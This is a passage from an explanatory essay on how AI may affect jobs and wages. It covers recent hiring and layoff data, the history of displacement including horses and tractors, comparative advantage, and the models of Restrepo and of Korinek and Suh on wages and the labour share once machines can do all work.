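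The timing also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* in the economist David Deming's newsletter, Forked Lightning. Economists writing on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, also found that unemployment among young graduates began rising before AI spread widely, and that remote work had contributed. Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

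When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their regression, the 18-point difference fell only to 15. The two teams therefore disagree even when they measure remote work in the same way. This may be partly because they count different things. If a firm halves its hiring at every level, juniors remain the same share of new hires, so Lambert and Schindler's main measure does not change. But the firm ends up with far fewer workers under 26, because its young workers pass that age and it hires fewer to replace them. The payroll data also run to June 2026, and the gap widened in the final year. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI, and their claim covers only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025.

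Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They used the government's household survey for June, July and August, when new graduates look for their first jobs. If AI were keeping them out of work altogether, it would likely show in those months. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

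This result and the 19 per cent gap can both be right. A graduate who hoped to be a financial analyst and now works in a café is missing from the analysts' payroll, but she isn't unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 showing that 5.6 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed and 42 per cent were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree. An unemployment rate can therefore miss many graduates who didn't get the work they hoped for, although the 42 per cent figure doesn't show that AI is the reason.

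Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In an October 2026 IMF study cited by Rost and Stephany, Ando and colleagues found that online job advertisements in 110 economies fell in AI-exposed occupations relative to other occupations after ChatGPT's release. The fall was not significantly steeper for junior posts. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession.

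Firms have clearly become less willing to hire young people for some kinds of office work. AI is probably part of the reason, since the gap has kept widening and is concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks to AI. Remote work and weaker demand for graduates probably explain a good deal too, and nobody has yet convincingly separated the effects of the three.

### Layoffs and total employment at the end of 2026

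UA.News reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies publicly blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month. Official figures in Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) show that 7.4 million people lost their jobs in layoffs from 2023 to 2025, or around 200,000 a month. The count of AI-related cuts leaves out posts that companies never filled, and may include some that companies blamed on AI because it sounded better than admitting poor sales. Goldman's model, which does not rely on announcements, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than its usual trend would predict, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

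National figures do not show clearly whether AI is reducing employment. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Yet weekly claims for unemployment benefit fell to their lowest level of the year, according to People Matters. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab's 14 October analysis found no clear link between AI use and employment.

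Even a real effect might not show up in such data yet. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model an economy where AI reduces the hours of work existing firms need and also makes it worthwhile to start new firms. Existing firms can cut hours quickly, while new products take years to develop, so losses come first. In the model, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent at once if the whole improvement arrives overnight. If it is spread over seven years, which is closer to how firms have adopted AI, hours dip by only a quarter of a per cent and recover after about seven years. Esposito and Zhang also compared American job gains and losses up to early 2026 and found no difference between industries with high and low exposure to AI. Their model predicts this result, but they point out that it is also what we would see if AI had had no effect on payrolls.

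### How displaced workers fared in the past

Over the long run, workforces have recovered from every earlier wave of machinery. According to an opinion article in The National, close to three-quarters of American workers were in farming around 1800 and fewer than 2 per cent are today, without permanent mass unemployment in between. Many people moved into new kinds of work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

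New firms provided much of the new work in the computer age. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while older firms lost nearly a million. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, so these totals don't prove that computers created the jobs. But the jobs tended to last. After five years, each year's new firms still had about 80 per cent of their original payroll. In the industries most exposed to automation, Esposito and Zhang found that existing firms had clearly fallen behind by 1982. Their evidence that new firms later made up the loss is much weaker, because the margin of error is larger than the estimated gain. Both researchers work at an AI company, micro1, but they report this weakness themselves.

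Even when the workforce recovers, people who lost their jobs can still suffer lasting harm. Goldman's research on individual workers since 1979 found that those displaced by technology had slower wage growth afterwards and were more likely to lose work again. Infobae reports official figures on people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9 per cent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. Among those back in full-time work, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey.

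Goldman also looked for early signs of the same harm from AI, in a note of 29 October based on more than 15,000 laid-off workers. Nobody had asked them whether they had lost their jobs to AI, so the bank scored each case on the occupation's exposure, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had eliminated the job. It treated the top 30 per cent as probably displaced by AI. Since 2025 these workers have taken about a month longer than others to find a new job, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. The delay was longer for workers aged 35 and over, so having to leave an exposed occupation seems to hurt older people more, although young people have had more trouble getting into one.

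### What these data can show about the future

Earlier workers recovered because there was still work that machines did not do, and today AI also does some tasks while people do the rest. The figures so far are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if machines could do the remaining tasks too.

The translation agency shows how employment figures can give little warning of job losses. Suppose cheaper translations have raised its orders to 300 a week, and it has hired two more translators, so twelve now check the machine's drafts. If a new version can then check its own drafts as reliably as they do for less than their wages, the agency no longer needs any of them for checking, however many orders it gets. An economist who studied its payroll a month earlier would have correctly found that AI was creating jobs. Steady employment figures for 2026 are therefore consistent with large job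 losses later, but also with no large losses at all.

The data could still show some early signs, because firms are unlikely to automate every occupation at once. If machines were taking over the remaining tasks, the hiring gap should spread from people in their early twenties to experienced workers, and dismissals should rise in exposed occupations. Employment should also start to fall in occupations where AI now helps people more than it replaces them. None of this had clearly happened in the Stanford data up to June 2026.

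A shortage of experienced workers could make these signs harder to read. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation, describes hospitals where AI has taken over the simpler cases from medical coders, who classify treatments for billing. New coders used to learn the job on those cases. If fewer beginners learn, experienced coders become scarce, and that scarcity alone may keep their pay and employment from falling. It would also give hospitals a stronger motive to automate the difficult cases.

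Tao Lin forecast that people would lose their jobs, move to other occupations and then lose those too. Goldman found that many workers probably displaced by AI, especially older ones, had moved to jobs at least as exposed to it as the ones they lost. That fits the first half of his forecast, but so far most people who lose their jobs are finding new ones.

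## Why being worse at every task does not by itself end paid work

So far, displaced workers have found other jobs partly because machines still do many tasks badly. Many economists think people would keep some paid work even if machines did everything better. They base this on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

### Cloth, wine and meals

Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, supposed that England needs 100 workers for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 workers for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it has an absolute advantage in both. If each country makes its own, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, England uses 200 and Portugal 160. Together they then produce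 the same amount of cloth and wine as before with 30 fewer workers.

The saving comes from the difference in how much wine each country gives up to make cloth. The 90 workers who make Portugal's cloth could have made one and an eighth times the quantity of wine, while the 100 who make England's could have made only five-sixths of that quantity. England therefore gives up less wine to make cloth, although its workers are slower at making it.

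Economists now apply the same reasoning to machines. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, points out that the leading models of automation have the same mathematical structure as models of trade, with workers and machines in place of two countries and tasks in place of goods. In these models, people may keep some tasks even when machines are more productive at every one, because leaving people idle would waste what they could produce. Susskind also gives a present-day example, in which robots can fold laundry more productively than people but cost so much that employing a cleaner makes sense.

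Suppose a machine can write 100 units of code or cook 50 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 unit of code or cook 2 meals. The machine is 100 times better at coding and 25 times better at cooking. But the person has the comparative advantage in cooking, because they give up only half a unit of code for each meal, while the machine gives up 2 units.

If she spends an hour cooking instead of coding, she makes two meals and writes one less unit of code. This frees the 0.04 hours the machine would have spent cooking those meals, and in that time it can write four units of code. Together they produce the same number of meals and three more units of code.

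### What her hour is worth

An employer can get two meals from an hour of the person's time or from 0.04 hours of the machine's, so he won't pay her more for the hour than that machine time would cost him. If a machine-hour rents for $1, her hourly wage cannot exceed 4 cents, and if it rents for $500, she could earn up to $20.

| Rent of a machine-hour | Most she can earn in an hour | Most she can earn in an eight-hour day |
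|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20 | $160 |
| $25 | $1 | $8 |
| $1 | 4 cents | 32 cents |

In general, the highest possible wage is a fraction of the machine's rent. That fraction is the person's output divided by the machine's, in the task where the result is largest. Here it is 2/50 for meals and 1/100 for code, so the wage can be at most 2/50 of the machine's rent.

She might earn less than the limit. If there are more people than it takes to cook every meal anyone wants, some will have to write code, and competition will pull everyone's wage down to what coding pays. At a rent of $500, coding pays $5 an hour. If there are so few people that machines still have to cook some of the meals, employers will bid the wage for cooks up to $20.

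As with the baker, whether the cook can live on 4 cents an hour depends on prices. When a machine-hour costs $1, having a machine cook a meal costs 2 cents, so an hour's pay still buys the cooking of two meals, as it did when she earned $20. But she can afford less of any good whose price does not fall with the cost of renting machines. If a room costs $30 a night, she has to work 750 hours to pay for it at 4 cents an hour, compared with an hour and a half at $20. Land may well be such a good, and the writer Matthew Barnett has argued that wages could end up very low because land is scarce.

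The theorem therefore shows only that people and the owners of machines can produce more together if they trade than if they don't. It doesn't show whether people would be better or worse off than they were before the machines arrived. The cook who earns 4 cents is better off cooking than coding, but she may be much poorer than her mother was. Susskind uses comparative advantage to argue that people will still have tasks, but he says it doesn't tell us whether they could make a living from them.

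### Whether machines stay scarce

The cook's maximum wage depends on the rent for a machine, which depends on how scarce machines are. When there are few, their owners can rent them out for the most valuable work and charge $500 an hour. But if investors can build and run more machines for $1 an hour each, they will keep adding them until competition brings the rent down to about $1. The cook's maximum wage then drops from $20 an hour to 4 cents, even though the machines have not become any better at cooking.

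The ease of copying AI makes this more likely. It takes around twenty years to raise and educate a new worker, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes. Each running copy still needs compute, and for physical work it also needs a robot. Tao Lin made this point about the billions of robots that companies would have to manufacture. The outcome therefore depends on how cheaply companies can make chips, electricity and robots. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model of the whole economy, wages depend on the compute needed to replace a person's work.

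Ricardo saw that his own result depended on a similar limit. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would gain if English capital and labour moved to Portugal so that both the cloth and the wine were made there. He thought this didn't happen because people dislike leaving home and owners feel uneasy about sending their money abroad. Building another machine instead of equipping another worker is equivalent to moving production to Portugal, but an investor can do it without leaving the country, so he has no such reason to hold back.

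Machines could stay scarce for a long time if people keep finding valuable new uses for them as quickly as companies can build them. This scarcity would help workers less if it came from a shortage of land or energy. The high price of renting machines would still support wages, but people would also pay more for housing and heating.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks comparative advantage will keep people economically relevant in the short term and make them more productive. As long as AI does only 90 per cent of a job, workers can spend all their time on the other 10 per cent and get far more done. He thinks comparative advantage could keep people relevant even after AI is better at everything, as long as AI remains expensive for some tasks or needs different resources from people. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap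 that this argument fails, and society to need another way to organise the economy.

The 90 per cent argument also depends on demand. As with the translators, a worker who can produce ten times as much keeps her job only if people want to buy much more.

Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) adds that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with them. In the cooking example, the person's hour saves the machine 0.04 hours, or 2.4 minutes. If instructing her and checking her work took three minutes of machine time, an employer would lose by hiring her even if she worked for nothing. Scarcity doesn't help here, because a higher rent makes the three minutes of supervision more expensive along with the meals. If the machine were 2,000 times as productive as a person at every task, an hour of human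 work would save it 1.8 seconds.

This is a different problem from low wages, because it can remove the job altogether. It is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because some work needs almost no supervision and people can work for one another without involving a machine. But if machines offer the same service for almost nothing, people who trade only among themselves will still struggle to sell it.

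### What happened to horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but it did not keep them in work. The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming before tractors replaced them all. He thought the past was a poor guide because, as Wiener had also argued, machines were moving from physical to mental work, beginning with the simpler tasks (1982, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

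His forecast has been wrong so far. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has been far lower for most of the time since. But a similar forecast about horses would also have been wrong for a long time. A horse towing a canal barge could pull about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, and some people expected canals to make most draught horses unnecessary. Transport became cheaper, customers sent more goods, and the demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, but only one was left by 1833. Yet passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

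*Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) describes what came next on American farms. At the peak, between 1910 and 1920, farmers used more than 21 million horses and 5 million mules. In 1910 they had only about 1,000 petrol tractors, huge machines that could thresh grain and plough hard, dry ground but could not weed between rows of growing crops. Manufacturers fixed these weaknesses one at a time. Ford brought out a small tractor in 1917, and in 1925 International Harvester introduced one with enough clearance to work among growing plants. A power lift for the implements followed in 1927 and rubber tyres in 1932.

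In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1954 farmers had 4.3 million tractors, and by 1960 the country's horse population was about 85 per cent below its peak. The horses and mules on farms were worth $2.6 billion in 1910 and little more than $230 million in 1954. Prices nearly tripled over that period, by Steckel and White's adjustment, so the animals' total value fell by about 97 per cent after inflation.

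A farmer could use comparative advantage to decide which job to give a horse he already kept. But keeping the horse made economic sense only if its work was worth more than its feed, stable and the time he spent looking after it. Hay became much cheaper between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but the value of their work fell further.

Ricardo had described the same calculation with horses as the new technology. In a chapter on machinery that he added after changing his mind, he imagined a farmer with a hundred workers who could get a larger return by giving the food of fifty of them to horses. The farmer would switch to horses, and the fifty men would be worse off unless his income rose enough for him to employ them as well.

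Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), gave a version with fuller numbers. Twenty farm workers produce enough food for themselves and six others, who make goods for the farmer. Five horses eat as much as eight men but do the work of ten. The farmer replaces eight men with the horses and can then support eight people making goods for him instead of six. He is richer, but the farm now feeds 20 people instead of 26. Senior thought this problem arose only with horses and working cattle, because they consume what labourers would otherwise have consumed. AI data centres also use land and electricity that people could use, so his exception may apply more widely than he thought.

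### How people differ from horses

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics online, has made the fullest case that machines will not displace people from work as they displaced horses. He first argued that AGI would not make human work worthless. He pointed out that workers have received roughly 50 to 60 per cent of income for two centuries, even though machines took over most of the tasks people did in 1800. Less skilled workers have also competed with growing numbers of people who are better than them at every job, and their incomes rose because they specialised and traded.

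Critics replied that companies can produce AI workers far more quickly and cheaply than parents can raise children, so human population growth is a poor guide. A human body also uses about 100 watts, which no employer can reduce. If a machine did better work on 10 watts, building another machine might be cheaper than feeding a person. Several of these critics asked Tabarrok about horses, and he answered with three differences between horses and people.

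Tabarrok first argued that people and AI are imperfect substitutes. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. If AI were a perfect substitute for people, an AI that did the work of ten programmers would also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, since they were about 100 times better at everything, whereas AI is likely to be much better than people at some tasks and only a little better at others. Even workers with and without a degree are imperfect substitutes for each other. So when AI workers become more plentiful, people can produce more by specialising. Tabarrok concedes that people's wages may still fall if the price of what they make drops faster than their output rises.

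His account of horses is doubtful. Horses could find their way home, graze and reproduce, which no tractor could do. Early tractors could plough but not weed. They were therefore imperfect substitutes, and manufacturers improved them until the remaining differences no longer justified keeping a horse. Amodei describes AI companies doing something similar when they find out what a model does badly and train the next one to do it better.

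The argument is also less reassuring for workers than it seems. If the machine in the cooking example were 100 times better than the person at both tasks, it would be a perfect substitute for her, and at a rent of $1 an hour she could earn at most 1 cent an hour. Because it is only 25 times better at cooking, she can earn up to 4 cents, but that maximum still falls as machines get cheaper.

Tabarrok's next difference between people and horses is that people can use tools. Farmers still make money although food has become cheap, because a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't. He expects AI to lead to inventions that make human work more productive, and to more investment in equipment for people to use. Horses benefited from some technology, such as canals, but people can clearly use far more of it. People's ability to use tools is a good explanation of why wages have risen since 1800.

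This explanation fails once machines can do all work, including driving the tractor. The owner would then pay a driver no more than a machine driver would cost, however much the tractor harvests. Investors would also have less reason to pay for equipment that needs a person if fully automatic equipment improved faster. Tabarrok suggests that people could move into running firms staffed by AI, but a machine that can do all work can also run the firm.

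High output per worker can be a misleading sign of how useful workers are, as Leontief (1979) showed with horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* While tractors were replacing horses, the harvest per horse rose steadily, although horses were becoming less useful compared with tractors. He noted that telephone companies had once needed several thousand operators to connect a million long-distance calls and now needed a few dozen. Output per operator would be highest when only one was left. Leontief doubted that wage cuts would solve the problem, because in many operations even very cheap labour could not compete with powerful machines.

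The last difference Tabarrok gives is that people own the machines. Horses did not receive the profits from tractors, and the people who did mostly spent them on things horses couldn't make. People who own AI will receive the income from it and can spend it on human services. Tabarrok expects much of this money to go to the least automated work, just as people who save time with a search engine spend little of the gain on searching and more on restaurants and health care.

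If machines could do all work, owning them would still protect people, mainly by giving them an income that isn't a wage. Someone who owned no machines would get nothing from this directly. The owners' spending might create jobs, but that is less clear. If a machine can cook and serve a meal as well as a person, customers will pay for a waiter only if they want a human one. Horses still work in racing and pony rides because customers want a horse, but these employ far fewer horses than farming did.

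The fall in the number of horses is also a poor forecast for people. Farmers bred fewer horses once the work disappeared, but employers don't decide how many people are born. If demand for human work collapsed, there would be just as many people, but they would earn less and need more support from others.

Tabarrok and his critics disagree less about economics than about how cheap and how general AI will become. He admits that his argument is not a mathematical proof and would weaken if robotics caught up with AI's other abilities, which his critics mostly expect to happen. The uneven abilities and the use of tools that protect workers today would then no longer guarantee them a living wage, and people would depend on what they own and what others are willing to give them.

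People would also have the vote, which is partly why Leontief thought they could avoid the fate of horses. He wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He doubted that the market would still spread the available work through shorter hours, as it had until the 1940s, so he wanted the government to shorten the working week while supporting family incomes. This would still be possible even if machines could do all work, provided governments still had to listen to voters.

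## What people would be paid if machines could do all work

The cook's wage could not exceed 2/50 of the rent of a machine, but that calculation took the rent as given. The value of a machine-hour depends on what else the machine could do, so working out people's pay requires a model of the whole economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) provides one. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

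### Work, compute and two premises

In the model, people and computers can both contribute to any kind of work:

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *X* is the amount of one kind of work that gets done, *L* is the hours people spend on it, *Q* is the compute used for it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. If *α* is 30 for delivering parcels, then ten human hours and 300 units of compute give 10 + 300/30 = 20 hours' worth of deliveries. Until someone knows how to make a machine do the job, *α* is infinite and compute contributes nothing.

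Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that *α* becomes finite for every kind of work. All work can then be automated, but some may take so much compute that people remain cheaper. Compute in the model also covers the energy and hardware that machines need for physical work. He includes even work that seems to require a human touch, because he thinks enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he doubts that people would still insist on a human. If he is right, the human touch makes *α* very large but still finite. If some customers want a person at any price, *α* stays infinite for that work and the assumption fails there.

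Restrepo's other premise is that compute keeps growing without limit. The world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007. He puts today's figure at 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate, and cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴.

He also distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can grow indefinitely only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows indefinitely. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics, science and defence. Work is supplementary if the rest of the economy can grow while the amount of that work stays fixed and it doesn't become ever more valuable. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists as examples.

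### Why people and compute end up adding together

In an invented economy that illustrates the model, each crate of goods takes an hour of factory work and an hour of delivery, so both are bottlenecks. The economy has 20 people, who can all do either job. Without machines, 10 work in the factory and 10 deliver, producing 10 crates an hour, or half a crate per person.

Engineers then automate the factory work. Replacing each human hour takes 10 units of compute, and the economy has 4,000 units. All 20 people now deliver, and output rises to 20 crates. The factory work for those crates takes only 200 units of compute, and the rest has no use because extra goods are worth nothing without someone to deliver them. One more person would add a whole crate, so competition between employers raises the wage to a crate an hour.

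Later the engineers automate delivery as well, using 30 units of compute an hour. Machines can now produce a crate by themselves with 10 + 30 = 40 units, so 4,000 units yield 100 crates. Each person who delivers saves 30 units, which is enough for another three-quarters of a crate. The 20 people therefore add 15 crates, and the total is 115.

| What machines can do | Compute available | Crates an hour | Wage in crates an hour | Labour share |
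|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Factory work | 4,000 | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| All work | 4,000 | 115 | 0.75 | 13% |
| All work | 40,000 | 1,015 | 0.75 | 1.5% |

While only people could deliver, extra compute was useless without extra people. Once machines can do both jobs, compute produces crates whether or not anyone turns up for work, and people add a fixed amount on top. Restrepo proves that this happens in any economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling people and compute together doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

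*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is now the total stock of compute and *A* is the output that one more unit of it yields, here 1/40 of a crate. *C* is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, here 20 × 30 = 600 units. Supplementary work that people keep to themselves adds a further amount, which doesn't grow with compute.

While compute is scarce, machines work only in the factory, where they have a comparative advantage. But compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so goods would eventually pile up undelivered if people made all the deliveries. It then becomes worthwhile to use compute for delivery too, and people can carry on delivering alongside the machines. This is consistent with comparative advantage because, as Restrepo points out, Ricardo's reasoning does not require both partners to specialise, and a large enough partner will produce both goods.

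### The cap on wages

If an employer in this economy had to pay a person more than three-quarters of a crate an hour, he would use 30 units of compute instead. In symbols, the wage *w* cannot exceed the replication cost:

*w* ≤ *A* × *c*

Here *c* is the most compute needed to replace an hour of the person's work in any of the jobs she can do. For the cook it was 0.04 machine-hours. In bottleneck work the wage ends up equal to the cap, because people and machines do the same work side by side.

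The cap also applies to supplementary work. Suppose replacing a pianist for an hour would take 200 units of compute, enough to make five crates. If there are many pianists and they earn two crates an hour, nobody will automate their work, but somebody would if their pay rose above five. Wages for such work therefore cannot keep rising with the economy. Restrepo concludes that some people may keep familiar jobs that machines never take over, but only because those jobs pay too little to be worth automating.

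### The falling share of income

When all work is a bottleneck, people earn *A* × *C* in total, out of an output of *A* × (*Q* + *C*). The *A* cancels, so the labour share is

*C* / (*Q* + *C*)

This is an upper limit, because the share is lower with supplementary work. It tends to zero as *Q* grows and *C* stays constant.

To get a sense of scale, Restrepo uses the brain's computing power, estimated at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, as a stand-in for the compute needed to replicate a person. At 10¹⁷ each, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second. The table gives the highest possible labour share for different amounts of compute.

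| Total compute (operations a second) | Brain at 10¹⁶ | Brain at 10¹⁷ | Brain at 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

At today's 10²¹, any labour share would satisfy the limit. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, there would be enough compute to replace at most a tiny fraction of human work at these rates. Compute grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, it would reach 10²⁸ around 2060 and 10³⁰ about a decade later.

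The brain is only a rough guide to how much compute human work requires, though, because a computer can add two numbers in one operation, while a brain uses the equivalent of billions. If developers found a way to replicate people's hardest work with 10¹⁵ operations a second, *C* would be a hundred times smaller, and the labour share would fall as if compute had grown a hundredfold.

A tiny labour share doesn't by itself mean low pay. When compute in the crate economy rises from 4,000 units to 40,000, the labour share falls from 13 per cent to 1.5 per cent, but everyone still earns three-quarters of a crate an hour. Nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

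### Why average wages can be higher than before

Restrepo also proves that people as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they would without any compute. He imagines 1 per cent of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moving to a zone without AGI and working as people used to. They would produce 1 per cent of what the whole workforce once produced. The economy they left would lose output equal to their pay, because in a competitive market people earn what they add to output. If their pay had been less than what they could produce in the zone, the move would increase total output. But a competitive market already produces as much as it can, so this is impossible, and total pay must be at least as high as before. In the crate economy, the 20 people together earn 15 crates an hour, and without machines they could make only 10.

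This result is weaker than it sounds. It applies to the total, so people with certain skills can lose as long as others gain more. It also compares AGI with a world without computers, whereas people today already work with machines that do part of the job. In the crate economy, everyone earned a crate an hour just before the engineers automated delivery. Automating it cut their pay by a quarter, though they still earned more than people without machines.

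The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. But a zone without AGI would need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case. The model also omits the cost of instructing people and checking their work, which Amodei thinks could make trading with them pointless.

Wages could grow, however, if AI also improves technology. In a second version of the model, Restrepo lets compute do scientific research, which makes every unit of compute and every hour of work more productive. Suppose compute grows by 20 per cent a year and research improves technology by 10 per cent a year. Output then grows by about 30 per cent a year. His formula implies that wages grow by about 10 per cent, because the compute a person saves becomes more valuable. Pay would double roughly every seven years while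 the labour share still fell towards zero. Output grows explosively in this model only if compute does.

### The path to the cap

How wages reach the cap depends on whether compute or know-how is scarce. Suppose the engineers in the crate economy can automate both jobs from the beginning but have very little compute. They use it first in the factory, where each unit replaces the most human time. The wage stays at half a crate until there is enough compute to do all the factory work, and then rises to three-quarters. It never reaches a whole crate, so it doesn't fall back. The sharp rise and fall in the earlier case happened only because compute was plentiful and the engineers took longer to work out how to automate delivery.

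Restrepo finds that the same contrast holds in general. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the work that needs the least of it, and people move gradually to other tasks. Each group's wages may fall for a while as firms automate one of its tasks, but total wages rise throughout. If know-how is missing, firms automate a task as soon as a system can do it. People whose tasks can't yet be automated can earn a large premium in the meantime, but they lose it suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. Inequality could rise sharply along the way. In practice, compute could limit automation at some times and know-how at others.

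### What the discussants doubted

Restrepo wrote the paper for a conference volume, and Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) responded to it in *Discussion*. They accept that growth could stop depending on human work but are much less sure that workers would benefit. They point out that the move to full automation would start from today's partial automation, not from a world without any, and that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The crate economy supports their argument, since the whole loss came in the step from partial to full automation.

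They also question whether people would still earn what they add to output. If the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they might change the rules for sharing income, and workers might come to depend on transfers.

Their objection to the definition of AGI weakens the argument less. They think compute could never replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. But they show that the economy can grow without limit even if machines do only some kinds of work, as long as those are enough to sustain growth. In their example, the value of an extra hour of the remaining human work is also capped, so wages for that work would be limited by what buyers are willing to pay, even though no machine could replicate it.

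The assumption of constant returns to scale matters more, because both the additive formula and the zone without AGI depend on it. If rare minerals limit output, doubling people and compute won't double it. The assumption can also fail because of consumer demand. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend more of their money on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. People may have had enough of some goods and want others mainly because their neighbours can't have them. If the extra spending went largely to work that people do, wages could stay higher than in the model.

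Their last doubt is whether compute will keep growing. Growth in processor performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013, and most of the recent progress in language models came from spending more on hardware. If that spending stops paying for itself, compute may level off. Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations per second and the world's compute levelled off at 10²⁶, the labour share could still be up to 89 per cent.

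They cited a best AI score of 16 per cent on the second set of ARC puzzles, against an average of 62 per cent for people, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more compute, but models have since passed that score. On the next set of puzzles, the best result rose from below 1 per cent in March 2026 to over 60 per cent in September. Better algorithms also weaken the argument, because they reduce the compute needed to replace a person. Thompson and colleagues themselves report that algorithmic progress in language models between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. The labour share could therefore fall quickly even if compute grew slowly.

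### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, concentrate on the period before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by complexity, measured mainly by the compute a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. On those tasks, a unit of capital, which includes computers and robots, does as much as a unit of labour. The tasks complement each other, as factory work and delivery did.

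People earn more than capital as long as they are scarce compared with it. If machines can do a fraction *Φ* of all tasks, people are scarce only when

*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

where *K* is the stock of capital and *L* the number of workers. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, it takes more than four units of capital per worker to keep people scarce. At 90 per cent it takes more than nine. Automation therefore helps workers for a while, since it puts idle capital to use, but eventually crowds them into too few tasks.

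In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital per worker and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. As that share grows from 83 to 91 per cent, wages fall by about 85 per cent. Machines still can't do about a sixth of the tasks when the fall begins.

Investment can delay the fall in wages by supplying more capital for people to work with. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing indefinitely if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, automation begins to outpace investment, and above 18 per cent, wages collapse. The simulations start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks, and produce four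 scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
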